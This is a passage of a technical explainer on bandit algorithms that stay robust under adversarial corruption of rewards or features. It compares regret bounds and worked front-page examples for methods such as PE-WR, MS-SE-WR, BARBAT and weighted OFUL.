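*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) covers arms on a continuous scale, where similar arms have similar means. It shows that if the budget is unknown, an attack on the order of the regret bound without attacks causes linear regret with probability at least one half.

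### Fixing the budget at √(T/K)

The simplest solution is to run SE-WR with a budget of √(T/K). This protection adds about K·√(T/K) = √(KT) to the regret, which is no more than the usual order for bounds that ignore the gaps. A larger attack may succeed, but K·C² is then greater than T, so the formula √(KT) + K·C², with logarithmic factors omitted, covers every attack.

For large attacks, the formula holds only because regret can't exceed T, so the C² term gives no real protection against them. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) gives the same argument with a budget of √T.

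On the three-story front page with a million visitors, √(T/K) is 577 minutes. If nobody attacks and every average equals the true mean, SE-WR loses about 3,100 minutes with this budget, while the rule that ranks arms with the same allowance loses about 1,430.

### PE-WR: a falling budget

PE-WR (phase elimination with wide confidence radius) is the first of two methods by Wang and colleagues that avoid a single fixed guess. It divides the run into phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase it pulls the surviving arms equally often, computes their averages from that phase alone, and discards arms by a rule like SE-WR's. In phase h it assumes a budget of

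Ĉ_h = min{√(T/K), 2^(H−h−1)}

where H is log₂ T rounded up, minus 1. The assumed budget stays constant at first and then halves from phase to phase. The table shows the phases that matter on the front page, with δ = 0.05 and no attack.

| Phase | Visitors | Showings per surviving story | Assumed budget | Lead needed to discard | Story discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 768 | 256 | 577 minutes | 4.86 minutes | None |
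| 9 | 1,536 | 512 | 512 | 2.25 | None |
| 10 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 256 | 0.67 | Horoscope |
| 11 | 6,144 | 3,072 | 128 | 0.18 | Recipe |

The total loss is about 4,600 minutes. That is more than SE-WR loses with a fixed 577, because PE-WR ignores data from earlier phases and discards arms only at the end of a phase.

Late in the run, the assumed budget Ĉ_h may be smaller than the true total C, and an attacker can then get the best arm discarded. But as with SE-WR, the mean of the arm that replaces it is at most 2(C − Ĉ_h)/N below the best arm's, where N is the number of pulls each arm received in that phase. Later phases may discard the replacement too, but N at least doubles each time, so the largest possible extra loss at least halves. Together, the losses stay below 4C/N per round, where N is from the phase that discarded the best arm.

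This also explains the C² in the regret bound. Let L be the number of rounds in the first phase whose assumed budget is at most C. The assumed budget halves in every phase and ends near 1, so about log₂ C phases remain. Phases double in length, so the rest of the run lasts on the order of C·L rounds. Each arm had at least L/K pulls in the phase of length L, which limits the extra loss per round to 4KC/L. Multiplying this by the number of remaining rounds gives a loss of order K·C².

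Suppose the attacker has 28 minutes and two nearly equal stories are still competing in phase 14, where the assumed budget is 16. Each story is shown 24,576 times, so a story that wrongly displaces the best one is at most 0.001 minutes worse, and the total loss over the remaining 900,000 visitors is less than 900 minutes. The attacker can't make the recipe win this way, because it is half a minute worse. Getting the harbour story discarded in the recipe's favour would take nearly 1,200 minutes of tampering within a single phase.

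The theorem gives a regret of order √(KT) + K·C² with high probability, again apart from logarithmic factors. The published algorithm caps the assumed budget at √T/K, which is too low for its proof. The proof assumes that the bound already exceeds T for any larger attack, but at C = √T/K, K·C² is only T/K. The cap of √(T/K) used here closes this gap without changing the order of the bound.

PE-WR's guarantee has the same order as the guarantee for a fixed budget, so any advantage has to appear in practice. In the attack-free runs of their ten-arm experiment, Wang and colleagues found that PE-WR had lower regret than SE-WR with a budget of √(T/K). Their published rules suggest the opposite order: with δ = 0.05 and averages equal to the true means, regret would be about 11,800 for PE-WR and 8,300 for SE-WR. Narrower intervals may explain the discrepancy, as they may for SE-WR's results at the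 largest budget, so a designer should simulate both methods before choosing.

### MS-SE-WR: learning which budget to trust

The second method, MS-SE-WR (model selection with wide confidence radius), runs about log₂ T copies of SE-WR-Stop, or 20 for a million visitors, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A selection algorithm repeatedly picks a copy at random, lets it choose the arm, and gradually favours the copies that earn the most. If the attacker has 28 minutes, the copy with a budget of 32 is the best choice, because smaller budgets don't cover the attack and larger ones cause unnecessary exploration. If the true total is above 1 and within the range of the copies, one copy's budget covers it and is less than twice as large.

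Wang and colleagues use the version of SE-WR-Stop whose regret is of order √(KTC) when the budget is valid. A general theorem about combining algorithms then gives two bounds on expected regret, depending on the selection algorithm:

- K·C·√T with CORRAL, which squares the factor √(KC) and keeps √T
- √(KC)·T^(2/3) with EXP3.P, which keeps the factor √(KC) and raises √T to T^(2/3)

In their growth with T and C, these match the best possible products for α = 1/2 and α = 2/3.

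The random selection creates a problem that the published proof doesn't address. Both selection algorithms estimate a copy's reward by dividing the observed reward by the probability of picking that copy. If the probability is one in a hundred, changing the observed reward by one minute changes the estimate by a hundred minutes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* describes an attack on algorithms that weight rewards in the same way, in which the attacker tampers only when the algorithm picks an action it rarely chooses.

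A rough calculation suggests that the EXP3.P bound still holds. If every copy keeps a probability of at least about T^(−1/3), the attacker can magnify a total attack of C to at most C·T^(1/3). This is at most √C·T^(2/3) when C ≤ T^(2/3), and for larger attacks the bound exceeds T anyway. A full proof would still need to include this step.

### Where the bounds cross

To compare the three bounds in a very long run, write C = T^b and treat K as fixed. Each bound then grows as a power of T, with these exponents:

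- PE-WR: 1/2 or 2b, whichever is larger
- MS-SE-WR with CORRAL: 1/2 + b
- MS-SE-WR with EXP3.P: 2/3 + b/2

The two MS-SE-WR bounds cross at b = 1/3, where 1/2 + b = 2/3 + b/2. The bounds for PE-WR and the EXP3.P version cross at b = 4/9, where 2b = 2/3 + b/2.

| Attack size | PE-WR | With CORRAL | With EXP3.P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (b = 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| T^(1/3) | 2/3 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
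| T^(4/9) | 8/9 | 17/18 | 8/9 |
| T^(1/2) | 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| T^(2/3) | Useless | Useless | 1 |

PE-WR has the smallest exponent for b up to 4/9, tied with CORRAL only at b = 0, and the EXP3.P version has the smallest for b from 4/9 to 2/3. The CORRAL version is never better than PE-WR while the CORRAL bound is below T, so where the CORRAL and EXP3.P exponents cross (b = 1/3) does not affect which method to use.

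The 2024 preprint by Wang and colleagues contains two errors that the published version corrects. First, Remark 12 gives the MS-SE-WR bounds as C·√K·T^(2/3) and C²·K·√T, whereas Theorem 11 gives √(KC)·T^(2/3) and K·C·√T. The remark's bounds are weaker and, according to the preprint, would result from the other stopping rule. They would cross at b = 1/6, but the remark lists crossovers of 1/3 and 4/9, which fit the theorem's bounds. Second, the preprint swaps the bounds for CORRAL and EXP3.P.

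For a million visitors, T^(4/9) is about 464 minutes. At that budget, PE-WR's K·C² is about 650,000 minutes on the front page, and the EXP3.P expression is about 370,000, before constants and logarithms. Always showing the recipe would lose 500,000 minutes. The crossovers therefore apply to much longer runs than this one.

The same caution applies to the experiment. Wang and colleagues tested attack budgets of 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 over 200,000 rounds, using the attack by Jun and colleagues. At 9,000, only MS-SE-WR's regret grew more slowly than T, which they describe as consistent with their theory. But even at 3,000 the EXP3.P expression is about 590,000, while no algorithm could lose more than 90,000 through its choice of arms. MS-SE-WR therefore withstood this particular attack at budgets where its theorem gives no useful guarantee.

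### When the attacker commits first

Random choices protect the learner if the attacker has to prepare false rewards before the learner chooses. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, gives a layered algorithm that runs several copies of arm elimination in parallel. The learner uses the first copy, or layer, about half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and so on. The attacker can't know which rounds a layer will get, so a layer used once in 32 rounds receives on average only 1/32 of the tampering. If the tampering totals 28 minutes, that is less than one minute. The layer's data are therefore nearly free of tampering, and when it discards an arm, all the layers used more often discard it too.

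An attacker who sees each choice can defeat this arrangement. Once the fast layers have wrongly discarded the harbour story, only slower layers can show it, so the attacker can save the remaining budget for those showings.

BARBAR, from *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, also chooses arms at random. Its regret against a committing attacker includes a term K·C′, where C′ is the total corruption the attacker prepared. Gupta and colleagues suspected that the factor K was unnecessary, because they could remove it in special cases. In one such case, the attacker corrupts each round independently with a fixed probability η, which shifts every arm's apparent mean by at most η and adds regret of order η·T.

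Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, removed the factor in general with BARBAT, the version of BARBAR with fixed block lengths. In BARBAR, an attacker who uses the whole budget in one block can lengthen the next, which makes the learner pull bad arms more often. BARBAT instead gives any leftover pulls in a block to the arm that looked best in the previous block. That arm may be the wrong one, so BARBAT lowers the permitted failure probability as the blocks grow. BARBAT doesn't need C′ or T as input.

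Two other approaches reduce the regret due to noise. Tsallis-INF, by Zimmert and Seldin, comes from work on algorithms that perform well with both fixed means and arbitrary rewards, but it solves an optimization problem in every round. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) avoids that computation by using SAMBA, an existing algorithm that slightly adjusts each arm's probability after every reward. The next probabilities depend only on the current ones and the latest result, so a false reward directly affects only one update and its influence then fades.

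| Algorithm | Order of regret, committing attacker, C′ unknown |
|---|---|
| Layered elimination | K·C′·Σ_a log²T/Δ_a |
| BARBAR | K·C′ + Σ_a log²T/Δ_a |
| BARBAT | C′ + Σ_a log²T/Δ_a, plus a term that doesn't grow with T |
| Tsallis-INF | C′ + Σ_a log T/Δ_a |
| SAMBA | (C′ + K·log T)/Δ, with Δ the smallest gap |

Liu and colleagues call SAMBA's bound optimal, which is true of how it grows with T and C′, but the bound also divides C′ by the smallest gap. With click rates of 5 and 3 per cent, the gap is 0.02, so the corruption term is fifty times BARBAT's, constants aside. SAMBA's step size must also be below a limit that depends on the gap, so the designer needs some idea of how close the best two arms are.

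More generally, *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* cites a construction by Wei and colleagues that turns suitable algorithms for a known C′ into algorithms for an unknown C′, increasing the regret bound by a factor of log T. No such conversion can work in general against an attacker who sees each choice, because it would give a regret bound linear in C for every C, which no algorithm can achieve against such an attacker.

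*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) achieves logarithmic regret on clean data for a finite set of actions, with an added term of order √C′ under corruption. This regret is measured on the altered losses, so the result doesn't contradict the minimum of order C′ for regret measured on true rewards.

*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves that if a seller setting prices doesn't know C′, no algorithm can guarantee regret of order C′ + log T with probability at least 1 − 1/T, even when the attacker fixes the whole attack in advance. In the proof, prices above one half never sell without corruption, but only those prices can reveal the corruption. A seller with low regret tries so few of them that an attacker can hide it. The result covers high-probability guarantees in pricing, so it doesn't conflict with bounds on expected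 regret for K arms.

### Paying for verified rewards

A learner that can verify some rewards, as Secure-UCB does, doesn't need to know the attack budget. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* also gives a simpler method, Secure-ETC (explore-then-commit). The learner verifies every reward until it has identified the best arm with a failure probability of 1/T. It then pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so later tampering has no effect. It checks each bad arm on the order of log T/Δ_a² times, and its expected regret is the usual Σ_a log T/Δ_a, however much the attacker changes the rewards.

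On the front page, a learner could explore using SE-WR's discard rule with a budget of zero, because the verified readings are genuine. It would need about 1,060 checks in a million visits and would lose about 350 minutes. With click rates of 5 and 3 per cent, the same rule would need about 290,000 checks of each story. The number of checks rises as the gaps shrink, so verification can be impractical when the gaps are small. Secure-ETC may also keep exploring until the end of the run, so Rangi and colleagues also developed Secure-UCB.

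If the number of checks is limited to B and the attacker is unlimited, any algorithm can lose at least of the order of

T·√(K/B)

on some problem. With B checks, the learner can't reliably detect gaps smaller than about √(K/B), and it may lose that much in every round. Adding the number of checks to the regret gives a combined cost of at least order T^(2/3) in the worst case. This doesn't contradict the logarithmic number of checks, which applies to a fixed problem whose gaps stay the same as T grows.

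When the attack and the number of checks are both limited, Secure-BARBAR spreads its checks equally over the arms and uses the verified averages to limit how far tampering can move later estimates. If the attacker must commit before seeing each choice, the added regret is, ignoring logarithmic factors, of order K times the smaller of C′ and T/√(B/K). With 3,000 checks on the front page, T/√(B/K) is about 32,000 minutes, so the checks improve the bound only against attacks larger than that. Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar method for an attacker who sees each choice, but it requires a known attack budget, and they leave the case of an unknown budget open.

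### Choosing a method

A designer should first find out whether trusted rewards are available, because they make the size of the attack irrelevant. The designer should then find out whether the attacker can act after seeing the algorithm's choice. If that is uncertain, it is safer to assume the attacker can, since the randomized methods lose their guarantee in that case.

| Situation | Method | Order of regret due to the attack or protection |
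|---|---|---|
| Verified rewards, large enough gaps | Secure-ETC or Secure-UCB | None beyond the usual log T; pay for the checks |
| Trusted budget, altered rewards | Ranking with widened bounds, or SE-WR | K·C |
| Trusted budget, swapped arms | MOUCB | K·A·R |
| No budget, attacker commits first | BARBAT or Tsallis-INF | C′ |
| No budget, attacker sees choices | Fixed budget of √(T/K), or PE-WR | √(KT) + K·C² |

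In the last case, the designer can start from the clean regret the site can accept and calculate the largest attack it can protect against. On the front page, accepting a loss of about 1,430 minutes with the ranking rule protects against any attack of up to 577 minutes. If the site can accept a loss of only 150 minutes, it is protected against attacks of up to 28 minutes.

The methods for unknown budgets handle attacks that alter rewards. If the attacker swaps arms instead and the designer knows an upper limit U on the range of means, PE-WR can treat each swap as a reward change of size U, because a swap changes the expected reward by at most U. The regret then also includes the reward lost to the swaps. Without U, PE-WR would have to estimate the range during the run, and MOUCB's method for doing so requires knowing A.

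## Extending the method to linear and contextual bandits

A site with thousands of stories can't show every story hundreds of times. It can use a linear bandit, where each story has a list x of d features and its mean reward is the weighted sum θ·x. The unknown weights θ are the same for every story, so each reading also gives information about other stories. In a contextual bandit, the available options or their features change from round to round, for example because some features describe the visitor.

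A shared θ also means that tampering with one story's readings can change the predictions for other stories. Suppose the site uses two features, the share of a story that is local news and the share that is about food. The harbour story is then (1, 0), the recipe is (0, 1), and θ is (2.0, 1.5) minutes. A new story about a harbour restaurant, (0.5, 0.5), has a mean of 1.75 minutes. If the attacker takes a total of 28 minutes off the first 56 harbour readings, the harbour average falls by 0.5 minutes and the prediction for the restaurant story falls by 0.25, even though nobody has read that story yet.

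The bias can also grow as it spreads. If the site has shown the recipe and the restaurant story but never the harbour story, its prediction for the harbour story is twice the restaurant average minus the recipe average. A bias of 0.1 minutes in the restaurant average becomes 0.2 minutes in the harbour prediction. An attacker who raises the recipe average lowers the harbour prediction by the same amount.

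### The offset with shared features

The offset for separate arms was C/N, and least squares gives a similar formula. Let V be the matrix that adds up x_s·x_sᵀ over all past rounds s, where x_s is the option that the learner chose. If the attacker changed the reward in round s by c_s, the bias in the prediction for an option x is

Σ_s (xᵀV⁻¹x_s)·c_s

The attacker's changes add up to at most C, so the bias is at most C times the largest value of |xᵀV⁻¹x_s|. When every story has its own feature, this bound is again C/N. When stories share features, the bound shrinks at a rate that depends on which options the learner has chosen, so a designer needs some control over those choices.

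Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, get this control by planning the choices in advance. Their robust phased elimination algorithm handles a fixed set of k options and an attacker who sees each choice and reward before acting. It runs in epochs that roughly double in length. At the start of each, it selects a small group of surviving options whose features together cover all directions well, and decides how often to pull each option. It then estimates θ from that epoch's rewards alone, so earlier tampering no longer affects the estimate.

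The algorithm discards an option if the predicted lead of the best one exceeds

2·√(4d·log(1/δ)/m) + 2Ĉ·q·√(8d)/m

where m sets the length of the epoch, Ĉ is the assumed budget and q = 4d·(log log d + 18) limits the number of options in the plan. The first term covers noise and the second covers tampering. As with separate arms, the tampering term falls as 1/m. It can do so because the plan guarantees every selected option at least m/q pulls, which stops the attacker from concentrating the budget on an option with very few readings.

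With a known budget, the regret is of order

√(dT·log(k/δ)) + d^(3/2)·C·log T

apart from log log factors. The number of options appears only inside a logarithm. For separate arms the attack term was K·C, so a site with 30 stories and two features gains a lot from the linear description. The constants are large, though. With two features and a budget of 28 minutes, the tampering term is about 31,600/m, and an epoch needs more than 63,000 rounds before the site can detect a lead of half a minute.

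If the budget is unknown, the algorithm lowers Ĉ over the epochs, much as PE-WR does, and this adds C² to the regret. The theorem covers attacks only up to √T/(q·log T). With two features and a million rounds, that limit is about 0.5, on a scale where mean rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the C² result is mainly relevant to very long runs.

Bogunovic and colleagues also found that the learner needs neither a budget nor deliberate exploration if the contexts vary enough by chance. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the highest predicted reward, then keeps learning about every direction, and its attack term grows only in proportion to C. To rely on this result, a site would need evidence that its visitors and stories vary that much.

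### How a wider confidence region multiplies the attack term

Robust phased elimination has to return to the same options many times, which is impossible if every visitor brings new ones. The standard algorithm for changing options is OFUL, a linear form of UCB. It estimates θ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty λ that keeps the estimate stable when data are scarce. The penalty adds λ to each diagonal entry of V. OFUL then picks the option with the largest

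θ̂·x + radius·s(x), where s(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

The number s(x) measures how uncertain the learner is about x. For separate arms it is about 1/√N. The radius is the same for all options, and without an attack it grows roughly as σ√d.

The obvious protection is to increase the radius enough to cover the largest possible attack. An attacker can use the whole budget on an option in a direction that the learner has hardly explored, where s is close to 1 even after the reading, so the radius has to grow by about C. But the learner uses the same radius in well-explored directions, where the allowance for tampering becomes C/√N instead of C/N. After 1,000 harbour readings with C = 28, the allowance is 0.89 minutes instead of 0.028.

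*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) traces the weak bounds of earlier methods to this step. Over a run, the values of s(x) add up to about √(dT), and multiplying them by a radius of order C gives an attack term that grows as C·√T. With the other factors, the earlier bounds were of order d√T + dC√T. They become useless once C reaches √T (1,000 in a million rounds). CRLinUCB, which learned almost nothing with its theoretical budget in the test described earlier, has a bound of this kind.

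### Giving less weight to readings in unexplored directions

He and colleagues keep the single radius but reduce the influence of the readings that make a large one necessary. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, multiplies each reading's contribution to the regression, and to V, by a weight

w_s = min{1, α/s(x_s)}

where the learner calculates s(x_s) just before adding the reading. A reading in a well-explored direction has full weight, and one in a new direction has very little. The weight depends only on the features, so the learner doesn't have to guess which rewards are false.

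The limit on the bias follows in one line. A change of c_s adds at most |c_s|·w_s·s(x_s) to the error that the radius has to cover. The weight never exceeds α/s(x_s), so this is at most α·|c_s|, and over the whole run tampering adds at most

α·C

Later readings only lower s(x_s), so the limit continues to hold.

For the front page with C = 28, σ = 0.5 and two features, the settings in He and colleagues' theorem give λ = 0.04 and α = 0.043. Before the first harbour reading, s is 5, so the weight is 0.043/5, or 0.0086. If the attacker puts all 28 minutes on that reading, the error grows by at most 28·0.0086·5 = 1.2. By the hundredth reading, s has fallen to about 0.43 and the weight has risen to 0.10, so the bound is again 1.2. The attacker therefore gains nothing by striking when the learner has little data. Widening the region without the weights would have required increasing its radius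 by about 28.

The table compares the allowances for tampering in the harbour story's prediction, assuming the site has shown only the harbour story and the recipe.

| Harbour readings | Offset for separate arms, C/N | Wider region | Weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 0.52 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.89 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.0028 | 0.28 | 0.012 |

For the first thousand or so readings, the weighted allowance is about 2C/N, only twice the offset for separate arms. After that the weights reach 1 and the allowance falls as 1/√N, but by then it is no larger than the allowance for noise. Noise takes longer to average out with the low weights, because the first 1,000 readings count as only about 470 full ones.

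The regret bound has two parts because each round loses at most twice the radius times s(x). With the chosen α, the radius is of order σ√d. In rounds with full weight, the values of s add up to about √(dT), which gives a regret of order d√T. In a round with reduced weight, s equals w·s²/α, and the terms w·s² add up to only about d, however long the run. Those rounds add about σ√d·d/α, or d·C. The total, apart from logarithmic factors and the noise level, is

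d√T + dC

The dC term is unavoidable because the hidden-arm problem is a linear problem with one feature for each of d options. The d√T term is unavoidable even without an attack. The regret of weighted regression therefore grows as slowly with d, T and C as any method's can. With C = 0, all the weights equal 1 and the algorithm is ordinary OFUL.

### Setting the budget in a linear model

He and colleagues set the algorithm's budget at √T when C is unknown, which keeps regret of order d√T for any attack up to that size. In their version of the trade-off theorem, R_T is an upper bound on the algorithm's regret without an attack, on every linear problem, and an attack of order R_T/d is enough to make regret linear. When the number of features d is large, an attack much smaller than R_T can therefore succeed.

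The budget also has to cover errors in the linear model. If the true mean differs from θ·x by up to ε in every round, the regression receives the same data as under an attack of size up to ε·T. An error of 0.01 minutes per visitor over a million visitors uses 10,000 minutes of budget, far more than the attacks considered for this site. If the designer budgets only for the attacker, the guarantee may fail even without an attack.

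Protection also raises regret on clean data in linear problems. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) compared several forms of OFUL over ten trials. Its multi-level weighted OFUL, which doesn't need the corruption budget C as an input, had higher regret than plain OFUL when C was zero. When C was 180 or more, it had much lower regret than the unprotected methods and only slightly higher regret than a robust version that was given the budget.

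### Changing rewards, extreme readings and clicks

Papers from 2026 extend these results to problems where the simple linear model fails. In one extension, an adversary chooses a new θ in every round, and an attacker falsifies the reward after seeing the learner's choice. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* uses an estimate whose sensitivity depends on a separate limit for each action, and avoids dividing rewards by choice probabilities, the step that magnifies tampering in MS-SE-WR. With a known budget, its regret is of order d√T + dC, the same as for a fixed θ. The best earlier bound had √(d³T) in place of d√T. For a continuous set of actions, the method needs a grid whose size grows exponentially with d, so an efficient algorithm with this rate is still missing.

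An attacker who must commit before the learner chooses an action is again less harmful. In the same paper's comparison, the best attack term is √d·C′ for this attacker and dC for one who acts after the choice.

Extreme but genuine readings create a different difficulty. A few visitors may leave a story open for hours, and the noise may then have no finite variance. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, assume only that the noise has a finite moment of order 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. Their algorithm limits the pull of any single extreme reading, and limits it further in poorly explored directions when C is large. Its regret is of order

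d·T^(1/(1+ε)) + d·T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε)))·max(C, 1)

With finite variance, ε is 1 and the bound is d√T + dC. With ε = 1/2, the attack term is multiplied by T^(1/6), which is 10 over a million visitors. Computation per round stays constant, whereas an earlier method for finite variance had to refit all past data every round.

The linear model needs another change for clicks, because a click rate must stay between 0 and 1 and a linear prediction can fall outside that range. Generalised linear models pass θ·x through a curve, such as the logistic curve. Where the curve is flat, a large difference in θ·x barely changes the click rate, so a small false change in the observed rate can shift the estimate of θ·x a long way. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* extends the weights of He and colleagues to allow for the local slope of the curve.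 Its attack term is d·(1 + κ)·max(C, 1), where κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope the model allows. If some stories have a click rate of 3 per cent, where the slope of the logistic curve is 0.029, κ is at least 34. The paper's lower bound is only dC, so it is unknown whether the factor κ is necessary.

That paper also deals with readings of unequal precision. A click rate averaged over a thousand visitors has little noise, so an ordinary regression gives it a large weight. But an attacker can falsify it as easily as any other reading, and the large weight then increases the damage. The algorithm therefore also reduces the weight of precise readings in poorly explored directions.

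### Attacks on neural contextual bandits

Neural contextual bandits replace the weighted sum with a neural network. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) tests five algorithms of this or a related kind against an attack that learns during the run. The attacker changes the features that reach the learner, not the rewards, and sees only the true features and the learner's choices. It trains a model of the learner on the last 400 rounds and updates it every 100 rounds. It uses this model to pick promising rounds to attack and to calculate changes of at most 0.3 per feature. A separate bandit algorithm adjusts how much the attack favours success over avoiding detection.

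The tests used restaurant ratings from Yelp, film ratings from MovieLens and a set of real and fake news articles. In each of 5,000 rounds, the learner chose among ten items, only one of which gave a reward of 1. The standard attack budget was 200 of these rounds, or 4 per cent. R-NeuralUCB, a robust algorithm that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives less weight to observations that look untrustworthy. RobustBandit is a protected linear method.

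| Algorithm on Yelp | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | 78.8 per cent |
| Neural-LinUCB | 76.6 |
| NeuralTS, which chooses partly at random | 66.0 |
| RobustBandit | 58.2 |
| R-NeuralUCB | 53.4 |

The robust methods reduced the attack's success rate but still failed in more than half of the attacked rounds. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's results for R-NeuralUCB on Yelp are inconsistent. The success rate is 42 per cent in other tables, and the total regret with 200 attacks is 673, 573 or 393, depending on the table. The new attack causes 2.8 times as much regret as earlier ones according to the paper's summary, but 1.3 to 1.9 times as much according to its table of different budgets.

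That table suggests that the harm outlasts the attacked rounds. Each round adds at most 1 to the regret, so the 200 attacked rounds account for at most 200 of the total regret of 393. With the weakest attack, which covered 50 rounds, total regret was 36, so ordinary learning probably explains little of the rest. At least 150 or so must come from rounds that the attacker left alone.

In a linear model, if the attacker adds δ to an option's features, the learner records the false features x + δ with a genuine reward whose mean is θ·x. This affects the regression in the same way as a reward change of −θ·δ. A designer can therefore include altered features in C if |θ·δ| is bounded, but must also add the reward lost when false features lead directly to a bad choice. The conversion is harder for a neural network because the same change to the features can have very different effects at different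 points.
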